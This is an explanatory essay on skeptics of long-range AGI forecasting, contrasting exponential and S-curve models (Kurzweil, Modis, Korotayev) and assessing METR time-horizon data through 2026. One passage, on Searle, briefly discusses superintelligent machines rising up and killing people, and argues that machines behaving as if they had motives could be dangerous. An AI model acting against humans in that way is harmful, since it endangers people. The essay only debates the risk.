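# Weak and strong skeptics of long-term technological prediction, and the obstacles to artificial general intelligence they cite

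## Who are the weak and strong skeptics, and what do they doubt?

Long-term technological prediction means predicting what technology will be able to do in ten years or more and how it will affect society. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known predictions of this kind concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Many people who work on AI expect AGI to arrive and transform society.

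Critics of that expectation fall roughly into two groups. Weak skeptics agree that technology can be predicted decades ahead, but think AGI forecasters have the growth rate or the model wrong. Strong skeptics think predictions that far ahead mean little, or deserve little weight compared with predictions for the next few years.

Mark Fisher and John Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, distinguish weak from strong skeptics in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disputes over AGI are mainly about how technology changes over long periods, and much less about the machines. The paper, dated January 2025, appeared in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, and they posted it online that August.

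### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period, with no ceiling. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) illustrates this with the story of the man who invented chess and asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth. By the last square, he owes about 18 million trillion. Growth like this can go on for a long time before anyone notices. In the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public didn't notice. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, which was hard to miss.

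An S-curve starts in much the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes for the growth of knowledge as

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is the amount of knowledge so far, X′ is the speed at which it grows, K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While X is tiny, K − X is almost equal to K, so the speed is nearly proportional to X and the growth looks exponential. As X nears K, K − X shrinks towards zero, and so does the speed. The speed peaks at the inflection point, when X is half of K. It is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential when all the data come from well before that point, so two people can look at the same chart of computer speeds and predict very different progress over the century.

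### The view that the skeptics oppose

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge built a forecast on this idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "Singularity" to mean the point beyond which human models of the future stop working.

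Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in Vinge's argument: accelerating progress, the intelligence explosion and competition. Vinge used accelerating progress to estimate the date. Largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The intelligence explosion explains why the change would be so large, since each generation of machines would produce the next on a shorter time scale. Competition is his answer to the objection that people might choose not to build such machines. Vinge thought the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

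He was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He acknowledged that those who doubted machines could have minds might be right, or that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. In either case, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

Kurzweil went further and proposed a general "law of accelerating returns". He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage provides the tools for making the next one, so the process speeds up. As a technology gets cheaper and better, people also invest more in it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil accepts that any particular method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve and stops improving, but he claims that another method then takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to one continuing exponential.

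Computing is his main evidence. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which progressed from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year after that. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

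Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. To derive the law, Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about W, which is that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, growth will fall below the projected curve. The chain of S-curves also continues only if a new technology replaces each one that levels off, and Kurzweil's evidence from computing consists of four such transitions.

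Kurzweil himself calls hardware necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and he expected the missing software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person) by 2029 and the Singularity to come around 2045. He seems to have based the 2045 date largely on extrapolating hardware trends, plus a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society.

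### Fisher and Severini's classification

Fisher and Severini use the term "transformationalists" for people like Vinge and Kurzweil, who hold that continued AI development will, or probably will, transform society. They call everyone who disbelieves this a skeptic. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending on its tolerance for epistemic risk, which is roughly the risk of error a person takes on by believing more than the evidence establishes.

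Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini include Vinge, Kurzweil, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in this group. Weak transformationalists think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, says it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and that neither is guaranteed.

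Their prime example of a weak skeptic is Theodore Modis, a forecaster who argues that growth under competition always meets limits and so follows S-curves. His research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Kurzweil maintains that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks, another weak skeptic, rejects Kurzweil's models as unscientific and wants a more dynamic one, but he does not object to modelling human history on a grand scale.

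Fisher and Severini count among the strong skeptics the philosopher Margaret Boden, who thinks the Singularity's proponents misunderstand the obstacles they face and who distrusts their long-range thinking in general. They also include two philosophers of mind, John Searle and Colin McGinn, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who declined to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years out.

Strong transformationalists accept the most epistemic risk and strong skeptics the least, so "strong" means opposite things in the two camps. Weak skeptics do not necessarily have milder doubts about AGI than strong skeptics. Modis, a weak skeptic, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that Kurzweil's version of the singularity will not occur in the twenty-first century, while a strong skeptic may have no opinion on the question.

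A bigger problem is that Fisher and Severini's definition of strong skepticism combines two different claims. They write that strong skeptics believe long-range predictions "cannot be meaningfully made or simply should not be prioritized" over shorter ones, because of serious roadblocks in current AI development. Anyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second, but a person can think that a thirty-year forecast has real content (say, a wide spread of dates with probabilities attached) and still advise a government to focus on the next five years.

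Each claim depends on different evidence. Whether long-range prediction can be meaningful is a question about foresight in general, and it applies to batteries and medicines as much as to AI. Testing it means examining how past forecasts turned out and the arguments over whether anyone can foresee an invention. Unsolved problems in today's AI have little bearing on it. Whether long-range prediction deserves priority depends on circumstances, including how far off AGI looks and the consequences of preparing too late. The roadblocks matter to this question of priority, because the case for looking only at the short term weakens if engineers get past them.

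The roadblocks also put strong skeptics in a slightly awkward position. They can say that nobody yet knows how to overcome an obstacle, which describes the present, but claiming that it will hold for decades is a fairly bold long-range forecast, the kind of claim they doubt. Both claims are also about machines, which fits poorly with Fisher and Severini's thesis that the dispute is mostly about history and philosophy.

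### Cases that fit badly

Searle is the hardest to classify. Fisher and Severini read him as holding that intelligence arises only from biological evolution, so that a non-biological intelligence is probably impossible. If that were his view, he would be making a confident long-term prediction about every machine that anyone will ever build, so he could not also be someone who refuses to make such predictions.

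Searle's own statements are narrower. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he wrote that he had not tried to show that only biological systems can think, and he called the question "up for grabs". He firmly denied that running a program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind. He had also granted, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), that a system could match a native Chinese speaker's answers and still understand nothing. His argument is therefore compatible with machines that match people at every task, and so meet the usual definition of AGI.

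Searle did make at least one forecast. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his review of a book by Bostrom, where he wrote that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up and killing people "is not a real danger", because they have literally no intelligence, motivation or agency. This doesn't follow from his earlier argument. If a machine can behave exactly like something that understands, it can presumably also behave like something with motives, and it would be just as dangerous to a person in its way.

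McGinn raises a similar problem because, as Fisher and Severini describe him, he doubts that consciousness can be understood at all, which is also a claim about what science will fail to do. Both philosophers would fit better under a separate heading for people who dispute what would count as a mind.

Acemoglu fits the priority claim well and the meaninglessness claim less well, because he did use a model to make a forecast, though only for ten years. Fisher and Severini also point to his low estimate, but that is a separate matter, since an economist could stop at ten years and still arrive at a high number. Modis also limits his forecasts, keeping to the present century and treating horizons of several hundred years as fantasy. On this point the two kinds of skeptic differ in degree, since the weak skeptic stops at about a century and the strong one at a decade.

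### Three questions under the dispute

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions, and they think that none of them admits of scientific proof.

One doubt is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether anyone could recognize it. Computers have long beaten people at narrow, calculation-heavy tasks without persuading everybody that they are intelligent, so Fisher and Severini conclude that intelligence depends partly on the observer. This is a minor problem for most forecasts, because people can check a forecast about which tasks machines will perform without settling what intelligence is.

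Another question is what time frame suits prediction, both in how far ahead to forecast and in how far back the data should go. Some long-range modellers fit their trends to data that begin with the Big Bang, while economists mostly work with decades. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 was 37 years away when he wrote in 1993, but in December 2026 it is about four years away. An objection to long-range prediction therefore applied to his forecast then, but it doesn't apply to someone who says today that AGI will arrive by 2030. A skeptic who wants to dispute that claim has to point to specific obstacles.

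The remaining question is what path growth takes. Fisher and Severini picture a race between innovations and bottlenecks, a bottleneck being a slow-moving part of a process that limits what progress elsewhere can achieve. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations pull ahead, the world heads for a singularity. Sandberg discusses a formula that makes a related point with a single number:

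X′ = gX^φ

X is again the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, knowledge still grows, but by a shrinking percentage. When φ is above 1, the formula gives infinite knowledge at a finite date, which hardly anyone takes literally. Sandberg treats this result as a sign that some factor outside the model would dominate before then.

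Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. This requirement is too strong. AI could reach human level along an S-curve if the ceiling is above human level, and it could fall short despite exponential growth in computing power if something else is lacking. The height of the ceiling matters at least as much as the shape of the curve, and it is very hard to estimate from the early part of the data.

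## Does technology grow exponentially or along S-curves?

Modis thinks the early part of a curve shows roughly how high its ceiling is. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that a trend that looks explosive today can grow about tenfold before it levels off. Kurzweil believes that computing can still improve by a factor of trillions. Both accept that there is a ceiling, so their long dispute over exponentials and S-curves is mostly about how high it is.

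### The gap between the two curves

Modis writes the logistic curve as

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t0)))

X(t) is the amount at time t, M is the ceiling, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. X reaches half of M at the midpoint t0, which is also the curve's inflection point. The constant a sets how steeply the curve rises. This formula solves Sandberg's growth equation, with M in place of his K.

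Long before the midpoint, the exp term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The formula then reduces to an exponential, E(t) = M exp(a(t − t0)), which doubles every 0.69/a years. Later, this exponential runs ahead of the S-curve. To find out how far, let p be the share of the ceiling reached so far, X/M. Rearranging the logistic formula gives exp(a(t − t0)) = p/(1 − p), so E equals X/(1 − p). The gap, as a fraction of the current value, is therefore

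(E − X)/X = p/(1 − p)

When an S-curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 5.3% higher, a gap nobody would notice. The gap grows to 15% at 13% of the ceiling and 100% at the midpoint. (These gaps are percentages of the S-curve's current value, though Modis describes them as percentages of the ceiling.) Modis picks 15% as the point where most people would agree that the two curves can no longer be confused. So a trend that still looks exponential is probably below 13% of its ceiling, which would put the ceiling at 7.7 times today's level or more.

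That is only a minimum, and the same trend is equally compatible with a ceiling a million times higher. For a maximum, Modis relies in *There Will Be No Singularity* on what he calls infant mortality. A tree seedling at less than a tenth of its final height may still get eaten by rabbits, and likewise, he says, no process can have a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10% of its final size. He combines the two limits and concludes that any trend now on the verge of looking explosive can grow only seven to ten times more.

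This argument relies heavily on the comparison with rabbits. A technology's effect on society depends on its size relative to society and has little to do with its own eventual size. Modis supports his 10% limit with three cases. US oil production had reached 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses in personal transport. World population was at 8% when its "explosion" began in the nineteenth century. Both figures are below the limit. The third case is Moore's law, which he puts at about 12.5% in 2012, but only by assuming that three doublings remained. The third case therefore presupposes the answer, and the other two are too few to support a general rule.

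### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

Take two technologies that both stand at a level of 1 today, and that both double every two years as long as they are far from their ceilings. The first has a ceiling of 10 and the second a ceiling of 1,000. The logistic formula gives these values:

| Years from today | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| −6 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
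| −2 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +10 | 7.8 | 31 |
| +20 | 9.9 | 506 |

Although the past values differ by up to 11%, the curves are hard to tell apart because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 2.06 years, instead of every two, comes within 2.5% of the low-ceiling curve at every two-year mark over the past decade. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and the same slightly slower growth would fit about as well. Measurement errors of 5% are therefore enough to hide the difference, and estimates of the speed or price of historical machines are often much rougher than that. Two forecasters could choose different curves from the same data, and twenty years later one of them would be off by a factor of 50.

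Modis knows about this problem. He cites a simulation study he published with Alain Debecker in 1994, which found with 90% confidence that when an S-curve is 23% complete, the estimated ceiling can be off by up to 75% in either direction. His fits to world population show how much the estimates can vary. An S-curve fitted to the years since 1900 flattens out during this century, while one fitted to the past two thousand years rises to 1.75 trillion people by about 2700. He describes this second curve as 23% complete and applies the 75% margin to it, but that can't be right, because the six billion people alive in 2000 were only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. He does add that forecasts for 2700 are closer to fiction than to science.

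Noisy data makes S-curves hard to predict, but uncertainty about the curve's shape is a bigger problem. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three perfect measurements would be enough to determine a logistic curve, because it has only three unknowns. But real growth need not be logistic. The logistic formula assumes that whatever limits growth acts from the start and strengthens in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. In another process, the limit might have no effect until late and then take hold suddenly. The early data would then look perfectly exponential, and more precise measurements wouldn't help predict the slowdown, because its cause would not yet have begun to act.

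New products are a plausible example. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and the people who buy ten years later may differ from them in income, habits and needs. If the two groups behave differently, forecasters can't use early sales to predict later ones.

Forecasters sometimes know the upper limit of growth without having to estimate it from the growth so far. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a score on an AI benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) can't exceed 100%. Such limits are much more certain than estimates from early data, but they don't show when growth will start to slow. Nobody has an equally simple limit for technology as a whole.

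### Does the chain of S-curves also level off?

Kurzweil's exponential is a chain of methods that each run out, so Modis has to show that the chain runs out too. He argues that the small S-curves of the individual methods add up to a larger S-curve, which he calls the envelope. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. A single larger S-curve describes each whole process.

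Modis uses this pattern to estimate how far along the envelope we are. The small curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards either end. When each lasts only 30% as long as the longest did, the envelope is about 87% complete. Modis gives the example of a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. He says the worker could conclude that the underlying technology is 87% exhausted.

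The evidence is consistent with both views. Kurzweil also expects new methods to replace old ones faster and faster, because he thinks progress accelerates, so an observer who sees this happening can't tell whether the technology is running out or speeding up. The two historical examples also come from processes with an obvious end, since the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are both finite. Saying where computing stands on its envelope requires knowing the envelope's height, which raises the same problem of estimating a ceiling from early data, on a larger scale.

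Modis also expects lulls between S-curves. In a regular chain of curves, he says, slow periods last about as long as fast ones, so a decade of slow growth should follow a decade of rapid growth. For microchips, he expected a lull of about twenty years, with a new series of curves perhaps starting around 2030.

Kurzweil replied in a comment printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He says he made the same point about S-curves in five sections of his book, in nearly the same language. He says his law covers only the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per constant dollar, or bits per dollar for communications, and not car accidents, AIDS cases or GDP. He also excludes the number of internet users, because the number of people doing anything must eventually level off, and the number of transistors on a chip, because it applies to only one method.

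He estimates the ceiling from how much matter and energy it takes to compute, store or transmit a bit, and thinks price-performance can still improve "trillions fold", about as much as it had improved since computing began. He also points to gains in software. Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert, found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

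Kurzweil expects growth to level off only after the Singularity, so for him the limit hardly matters. Modis's most generous factor, 14, allows a little under four doublings, while Kurzweil's factor of a trillion allows about forty. At Kurzweil's rate of about one doubling a year, growth would reach Modis's ceiling in about four years and Kurzweil's in about four decades.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument about measures, because the cost of a calculation directly affects what AI developers can afford, unlike the number of people online. But choosing the measure makes his law hard to refute, since whenever a trend levels off, he can say that it belonged to one method and was never a basic measure. A physical limit rules out going further, but it doesn't show that engineers will get near it or that anybody will pay for the attempt.

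### How did Modis's own forecasts turn out?

Modis made several forecasts specific enough to check. In the best-known one, made in a 2005 article and repeated in 2012, he argued that the internet rush was over. He said that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, that use in the European Union should not rise much above 67%, and that use in the rest of the world would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

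In the American case, a plateau of several years was poor evidence of a limit. According to the World Bank's *Internet users for the United States*, the share of people online stayed between 69.7% and 74.7% from 2010 to 2014, so Modis's forecast of a ceiling still looked accurate in 2014. But the share was 90.3% by 2020 and 94.7% by 2024 in the same series. Fisher and Severini, who use a figure of about 92%, also treat the forecast as a miss.

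The forecast for Europe has probably failed by a similar margin. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimate that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet.

The forecast for the rest of the world did worse. According to ITU figures in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), the share of all people online passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU was online in 2019, more than 40% of people elsewhere were too. By 2026, the world figure was 76%. The United States and the EU together have about 800 million people, so roughly 74% of people elsewhere now use the internet, more than twice Modis's ceiling.

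He did not think that 33% would last forever. He expected about a decade of slow growth, after which use in Africa, China and India would grow by a large factor once roads, schools and incomes had caught up. But the world share doubled during that decade. Fisher and Severini note that he presented the 2005 forecast as notional and accepted that new data could change the curve.

Modis did better with AIDS deaths in the United States. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species, and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths by the late 1990s. Data up to 1998 show that the share peaked at around that level in about 1995 and then declined as treatments improved. A forecast from the 1980s that natural gas would steadily replace oil as the world's main source of energy was less accurate. Modis reports that twenty years later,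 coal had persisted at the expense of gas. He concluded that the gap between the forecast and actual energy use was putting pressure on the system and would probably close through the efforts of environmentalists. This is an odd way to treat a failed forecast, because it allows the curve to be right whatever happens.

Modis forecasts that Moore's law will run its course by the late 2020s, when the number of transistors per microprocessor will have reached its ceiling. That deadline is close but has not passed. He forced the S-curve to level off by then rather than deriving the date from the data, and called the constraint conservative. If transistor counts do stop rising on time, that would support his judgement about chips, but not show that fitting S-curves can reveal a ceiling.

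Kurzweil drew a straight band through US GDP figures on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, and relied on a correlation close to 1. Modis objected that a correlation can stay close to 1 even when the data bend steadily away from the line. He used the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the data and the curve, and found that the logistic curve fit better, at 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that GDP was almost at the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

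The logistic curve's better fit to past data is weak evidence for it, partly because its formula has one more adjustable number than the exponential one. A midpoint in 2013 implies that the US economy will never be much more than twice as large as it was that year. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate equals a(1 − p), so growth of, say, 2.5% at the midpoint would fall to about 1.7% by 2026. Recessions and recoveries routinely move growth by more than that within a year or two, so the thirteen years since 2013 are too short to test the forecast.

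### The curve of all history

Modis's last forecast concerns change in general, and it comes from a dataset that Kurzweil also used for a central chart in his 2005 book. Modis gathered 302 turning points from about fifteen timelines of cosmic and human history and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, if the time until the next milestone is half as long, the milestone brings twice as much change.

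Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the amount of change per milestone. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days, and then infinite change in about 2022 or 2023, which did not happen. The S-curve puts the peak of change in the 1990s and the next milestone in 2033. If historians choose the generative AI of the early 2020s as the next milestone, it will have arrived about ten years before the S-curve's date and more than ten years after 2009, the exponential's first date.

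The big historians, who look for patterns running from the Big Bang to the present, have taken this further. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, noticed that Kurzweil had misidentified his own curve. An exponential never becomes infinite at a finite date, and the milestone series does. Korotayev converted the gaps between milestones into a rate and fitted

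y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola. The gap to the next milestone is always about half of the time left until 2029, so infinitely many milestones would have to fit in before that year. The fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The physicist Alexander Panov had compiled his own list in Moscow, without knowing of Modis's and from entirely different sources, and it gave nearly the same formula, with a singularity in 2027.

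Korotayev does not expect a singularity in either year. He cites a precedent from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population since the time of Christ had followed the same kind of hyperbola, which became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth left that path in the early 1970s and has been slowing since, and the date passed last month without a singularity. Korotayev thinks the milestone curve will also leave its hyperbola, and that its singularity marks an inflection point, with the slowdown having started some decades before it. His conclusion is close to Modis's, although his curve is steeper than Kurzweil's.

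A simpler explanation for such an excellent fit is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If someone lists turning points so that each gap is about half of the time left before the present, the list automatically produces a hyperbola with a singularity close to the date when it was made. Modis and Panov made their lists in the early 2000s, and on a scale of billions of years, 2027 and 2029 are practically the same date. Using different sources doesn't remove this bias if their authors share it. Modis raises the possibility himself, after a woman told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. Korotayev admits that he seriously doubted how both men had chosen and dated their milestones, and that he took them seriously only when the two formulas agreed. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper, 2020), a review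 of a collection that Korotayev co-edited, reports that Korotayev later returned to the question of perception and concluded that the hyperbola was real.

Snooks, who contributed a chapter to that collection, accuses Kurzweil and others of historicism, the belief that history follows a course fixed in advance, and of using models too simple to support their conclusions. According to Harper, Snooks wants detailed empirical work to come before the mathematics, and when he works in that order, he finds that the long trend is exponential, not hyperbolic. An exponential does not become infinite at any date, so on Snooks's account history could keep accelerating without limit and never reach a singularity.

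But Snooks's remedy is still a curve through all of history, and the collection as a whole gives little reason to trust such curves. Another contributor accepts the general pattern of hyperbolic growth, adjusts how it behaves near the end and gets a singularity in 3930. Modis, in his chapter, calls forecasting a singularity "pure speculation".

### What would justify an S-curve?

Fisher and Severini argue that the S-curve needs as much scrutiny as the exponential, although skeptics often treat it as a cautious assumption that needs no defence because nothing grows forever. The S-curve suits a population of animals on limited land, or a percentage, which has a built-in maximum. Anyone who applies it to technology or to history at large is treating very different processes as cases of one natural law, and is assuming the limit that the curve is supposed to explain.

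Modis's record supports them. He missed badly on internet use, the kind of quantity that suits an S-curve best, because he estimated the ceiling from the data when the only limit he could be sure of was 100%. Nothing grows forever, but growth could still continue for four more doublings or for forty. A weak skeptic who expects AI to level off soon has to identify what will slow it down, such as falling research productivity or a resource shortage, and show that it will slow progress significantly before machines reach human level.

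## Is AI progress already slowing?

As of December 2026, none of the main measures of AI capability shows a slowdown, and several suggest that progress has sped up since 2024. These measures mostly cover programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, so they provide much less evidence about progress in other areas. The question looked more open in February 2026, when three researchers fitted an S-curve to the best-known data and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed.

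### How METR measures progress

The data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, a measure with no ceiling, because most benchmark scores stop at 100%. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

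METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. To turn the scores into a horizon, METR fits a curve for each model:

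log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, and METR fits a and b to the model's results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. This is a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success falls as tasks get longer, and fitting it requires no assumption about growth over time.

METR estimates the growth trend separately by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the points. The line represents exponential growth in the horizon, and its slope gives the doubling time.

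A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than have an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On the original set of 170 tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster growth in recent years, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from the new task set, which lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, making the line between them steeper.

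The human times are a weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. But if those people all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

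### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original time-horizon estimates for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed the inflection far in the future.

METR objects to such fits because a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, a problem Modis ran into with internet use. The objection applies to METR's distant inflection point as much as to the one in 2025.

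The S-curve appears to fit much better than METR's exponential when errors are measured in minutes, which is the measure Ge and colleagues minimized to fit it. METR instead minimized errors in logarithms. The S-curve's mean squared error is 27.37, against 339.93 for the exponential, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes against 18.

The newest models dominate the error when it is measured in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts half the correct horizon for both GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes. The second miss adds about a thousand times as much to the squared error as the first, though both would count the same in logarithms. The S-curve can therefore fit the early models badly and add almost nothing to its error, while METR's line has to match the growth from GPT-2 onwards and is then scored in minutes. Ge and colleagues themselves say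 that the two figures are not directly comparable.

Fitting the trend to the logarithm of the time horizon is probably better than fitting it to the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least precise measurements.

### Two abilities that multiply

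Ge and colleagues also propose a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. Their second model splits a language model's horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is base ability, which comes mainly from training on large amounts of data. R is reasoning ability, which comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. R is zero for models without that training. In the main version, B and R each follow an S-curve between 0 and 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

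Because base ability and reasoning are multiplied together, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Growth then came mainly from reasoning, for which the fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2026.

This is much like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves with only two links. Ge and colleagues prove a more general result for any fixed number of S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then at a shrinking percentage rate as the curves level off one by one, and flattens after the last. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore betting that new breakthroughs will keep adding curves. The paper calls this a sensible bet after a decade full of breakthroughs,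 but not a certain one.

They say they offer no rigorous forecast of their own and consider continued exponential growth plausible. They aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. The curves still imply predictions that can be tested against later models.

### The ceiling did not hold

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109. The simple curve must therefore have stood at roughly 100 to 110 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, and its ceiling is twice that, or about three and a half hours. These are the later measurements:

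| Model | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not available | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not available | 16 hours or more |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling on the original tasks, the same ones Ge and colleagues used. METR published the estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint's data stop one model earlier. The estimate was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and included values well below the ceiling.

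Results from the next models settled the matter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was 8.5 to 55 hours. The change of tasks explains only a little of this. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose, brings it to about five and a half hours, still well below the bottom of the Mythos interval.

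METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes, doubling every 196 days gives about 8 hours by May 2026, doubling every 131 days gives about 16 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 41 hours. The 131-day rate matches Mythos best, which suggests that the faster growth since 2023 continued, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it sped up further.

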